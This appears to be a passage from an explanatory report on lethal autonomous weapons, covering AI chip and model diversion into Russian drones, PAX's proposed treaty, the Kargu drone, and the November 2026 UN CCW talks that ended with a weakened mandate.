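Even a company that keeps its promise controls only its own sales. Its products can still end up in weapons through diversion, when someone resells or repurposes them for a use the maker never agreed to.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukraine has documented these as the first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The account relies on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

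Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the petrol station. It flew without any link to its operators and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen a type of target, but nobody could call off the attack when it went wrong.

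The chip was part of a Jetson Orin, a small computer that runs AI inside a machine. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. A pledge by Nvidia would therefore probably have made no difference. An ethics committee cannot screen resale buyers, and a contract clause binds only the first buyer. The kind of monitoring VisionLabs described to PAX is feasible for a software firm that knows its partners but much harder for a company that sells computers through distributors. Nvidia could cut off distributors whose computers turn up in weapons. That might make the computers scarcer and more expensive in Russia, but it would not recover those already sold.

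Diversion can involve AI models as well as chips. In September 2026 Anthropic said Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze attack drones, according to a Guardian briefing that Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to. Companies that run models on their own servers have more control than chip makers, because they can close a customer's account. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But a company must first recognise what a user is doing, and software that helps a drone follow a vehicle may look similar whether it is for filming or for an attack. A company also cannot take back a model that it has published for anyone to download.

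A maker's refusal has more force when the customer needs its continuing help. According to Biddle, the Pentagon contracts of July 2025 provide for the companies and the military to exchange information. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher he interviewed, described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. A reseller cannot supply that kind of help. The Pentagon evidently valued Anthropic's help, since Amodei says it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards.

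But other companies could offer similar help. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir became its main software supplier. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI reached an agreement within days, and seven more companies had signed by May. Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still get this kind of technology unless Anthropic's main competitors also refused.

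## What rule has PAX sought at the United Nations, and how close is it?

A company's promise binds only that company, so PAX wants states to agree on a treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people, and it would set rules for all others. About 100 states want legally binding rules, but the conference that could have opened negotiations ended on 21 November 2026 with a weaker mandate, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate".

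### What the treaty would ban and allow

PAX gave its most detailed account of the treaty in *Increasing complexity*. Kayser and Pletsch build on PAX's standard of meaningful human control by also requiring that soldiers be able to explain an attack's effects afterwards, so that someone can be held accountable for those effects. Soldiers must know what could trigger the weapon, but they do not have to be engineers, just as drivers do not have to understand a combustion engine. The treaty would ban any weapon that makes this kind of control impossible.

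It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if the user had good control over them. PAX thinks attacking people because they match a simplified profile violates human dignity. It also worries about bias, citing a study in which facial recognition systems had error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for white men. Targeting people also raises a legal problem, because a soldier, unlike a tank, can surrender and stop being a lawful target, and a sensor may not register the change.

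Some autonomous weapons would remain legal. Air defence guns such as the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx have long been able to fire at incoming missiles by themselves, and have caused much less concern. Their operators are close by, they cover a limited area, and they look for one simple kind of target. Kayser and Pletsch worry more about mobile weapons that use AI, recognise many kinds of target or work in swarms, and they suggest rules for each of these technologies:

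- **Artificial intelligence:** The treaty could ban "black-box" systems, whose workings people cannot sufficiently understand, from finding and attacking targets. It could also ban generative AI, which can make things up, from this role, and stop weapons from learning during a mission.
- **Automatic target recognition:** The description that a weapon uses to recognise a target should be narrow and stay fixed during a mission unless a person approves a change. It could cover only objects that are military by nature.
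- **Swarms:** Users should be able to limit the number of drones and targets. The treaty should limit or ban emergent behaviour, which arises from the drones' reactions to each other without anyone having programmed it.

The rule on black boxes would affect a lot of current technology. Kayser and Pletsch note that developers have increasingly used deep learning for target recognition since the 2010s, and that such systems are often black boxes. Armed forces could reply that thorough testing shows what a system will do even if nobody can trace how. The comparison with a car partly supports this reply.

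But tests can be misleading. Kayser and Pletsch describe an algorithm that had apparently learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. In a military test, marines escaped detection by hiding in boxes or doing somersaults. Developers have little reliable data from wars to train the software on, and enemies will try to fool it.

### The Kargu

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), written for Stop Killer Robots, describes ten systems from six countries, including armed boats, ground vehicles and four loitering munitions. Kayser did not claim that they were all autonomous weapons. Most let a person decide whether to attack, but many could be set up to attack without human approval. He expected the human role to shrink in small steps.

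One of the ten was the Kargu, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. It is a seven-kilogram, multi-rotor drone that can fly for half an hour. Its operator can approve an attack or abort the mission from a portable ground station. The operator can also enter a target's coordinates and let software steer the drone there, but a person has still chosen the target.

The Kargu's software can also recognise and track targets. STM has reportedly worked on facial recognition for it, and says one ground station can control a swarm of up to 30. The company has said publicly that "ethically a human should be involved in the loop". Kayser points out that the Kargu may still be technically able to attack by itself. By his figures, it can fly 15 kilometres but communicate over only five to ten, so on a long flight the operator might be unable to stop it.

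It is much less clear how armies have used the Kargu. Kayser cites a UN report that it was used in Libya, where the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator. That description fits both a drone that flies to coordinates a person entered and one that picks its own target. The passage also does not establish that a Kargu killed anyone on its own. Kayser found no confirmation of reports that Azerbaijan had used the drone too.

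PAX's treaty would therefore treat the Kargu drone differently depending on its settings and orders. If an operator approves each attack, the Kargu is not an autonomous weapon by PAX's definition. If it searches for tanks by itself in a small area where the user knows there are no civilians, it might be legal. If it searches for people by itself, the treaty would ban it.

### Evidence from Ukraine

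When Kayser and Pletsch wrote about Ukraine in 2023, they had only hints that autonomous weapons were in use there. Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian Lancet drone with an Nvidia processor that was well suited to image recognition but also to navigation. Ukraine's digital minister, when asked whether the country had technology that could find and attack targets without human control, said he would answer after the victory.

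Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account of the drone swarm near Bakhmut is the clearest report yet that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers. The description of how deadly the drones are comes from their maker, who has a commercial interest in that reputation.

People had selected the area for the attack. Whether that gave them enough control by PAX's standard depends on the size of the area and what they knew about who was there. If the drones were searching for people, however, the treaty PAX seeks would ban them regardless of how much control people had.

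Such attacks still seem to be uncommon. Activists said in November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Militaries have a strong reason to use more such drones, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its mission alone remains useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kayser and Pletsch cite, thinks jamming is driving both Russia and Ukraine to put more AI in their weapons.

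### PAX's work in Geneva and The Hague

PAX has no vote at the UN, so it tries to influence member states through research, briefings and statements, often as part of Stop Killer Robots. Roos Boer gave the campaign's statement in Geneva in September 2025, when governments were discussing a draft by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks. According to Reaching Critical Will (2025), 42 states said at that session that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his text, and the campaign welcomed this as a real step forward.

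Delegates were also debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. PAX would accept different wording. Kayser and Pletsch use "meaningful human control" but write that how it is defined and applied in practice matters more than the term.

PAX lobbies the Dutch government and argued for a treaty in a 2023 policy brief. Two official advisory bodies stressed the importance of both regulation and investment in their 2021 joint report to the government on autonomous weapons. The government has accepted part of PAX's reasoning. In a 2022 working paper, the Netherlands and six other European states wrote that commanders and operators must understand a weapon well enough to predict and explain its behaviour.

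However, the Dutch government also worries about limiting its own options. Ruben Brekelmans, as defence minister, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. They want responsible limits on military AI but fear that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them. In den Bosch's draft does not show what Dutch policy is, because a chair has to look for wording that every state will accept.

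### Why a majority has not been enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agenda, a mandate or a final text, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons cannot outvote Russia or the United States.

CCW states held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2021 the CCW review conference failed to agree on how to proceed, notably after opposition from Russia and the United States, Amnesty International UK reported. Clare Conboy, a spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, told Fortune (2021) that technology was beginning to outpace diplomacy.

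In 2023 the experts received a new mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations (2025). They could then discuss what a treaty might contain without committing anyone to adopt one. According to the Government of the Netherlands, this was their first three-year mandate, and states asked them to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

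Supporters also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Only about 100 states want binding rules, so voting for the resolution did not necessarily mean supporting a treaty. The resolution could not force CCW states to negotiate.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The report was not binding, and human rights groups complained that it weakened protections for civilians, according to the OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026). States had to decide at the next review conference, in November, whether to start negotiations based on this work.

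### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, 50 states including Ireland, France and Germany called for a strict negotiating mandate. Experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations.

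Russia held up the conference from its first day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates continued the talks informally. On Friday 20 November, the talks ran past their deadline and delegates were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

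In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the central sentence changed. He works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but news reports match his account of the result.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
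| Saturday, around 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that states that wanted binding rules gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

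Under the mandate, states are to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. The instrument could be binding, but the mandate does not require that. Even if the experts write a strong text, any CCW state can block its adoption.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. The new mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023, because states are now supposed to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But PAX sees the loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" as serious, because they described the treaty it wants, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest.

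### Who opposed binding rules, and why

Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had sought consensus while Russia was acting in bad faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

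Stanciuc writes that, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both countries had signed the call for a strict mandate a month earlier, so support for the treaty was weaker than the number of signatures suggested. China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or were at least willing to consider one.

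Some opponents of a treaty argue that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it relies on people judging each attack and does not specify how much they must know or how long they may leave a weapon to search for targets. PAX's treaty would specify those details. States could also write them into non-binding guidelines, so the case for a treaty depends on whether a legal duty would restrain armed forces better than guidance would.

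The prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described is a harder problem. PAX sees the danger of an arms race as a reason for a treaty that binds rivals. But a treaty removes the dilemma only if each side can trust the other to comply, and compliance would be difficult to check. Kayser and Pletsch write that the human approval built into most current weapons could easily be removed. An inspector can count landmines but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires that approval.

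States also disagreed about how much time they needed. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the American request for five years and said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

### A treaty without the military powers

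After the failure of 2021, campaigners thought they might need a separate process, like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold now argues that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. Willing states could hold their own conference, or supporters could seek a mandate from the General Assembly, and Russia could not veto either.

But a treaty binds only the states that join it. Russia, the United States and Israel have not joined the treaty on cluster munitions, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the one banning nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still stop its members from buying or making them, and require companies in those countries to comply. That would go further than the voluntary pledges PAX sought in 2019, but it would not bind the Russian forces behind the Zaporizhzhia attack or the Pentagon's AI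 suppliers in the United States unless their governments joined.

Supporters can therefore work through the CCW, which includes the main military powers but lets them block any result, or through a separate process that could produce PAX's treaty without them. They could also do both, using the two years until the experts report to build support for talks elsewhere. Some governments may hesitate to leave the CCW while it still has a mandate, however weak.
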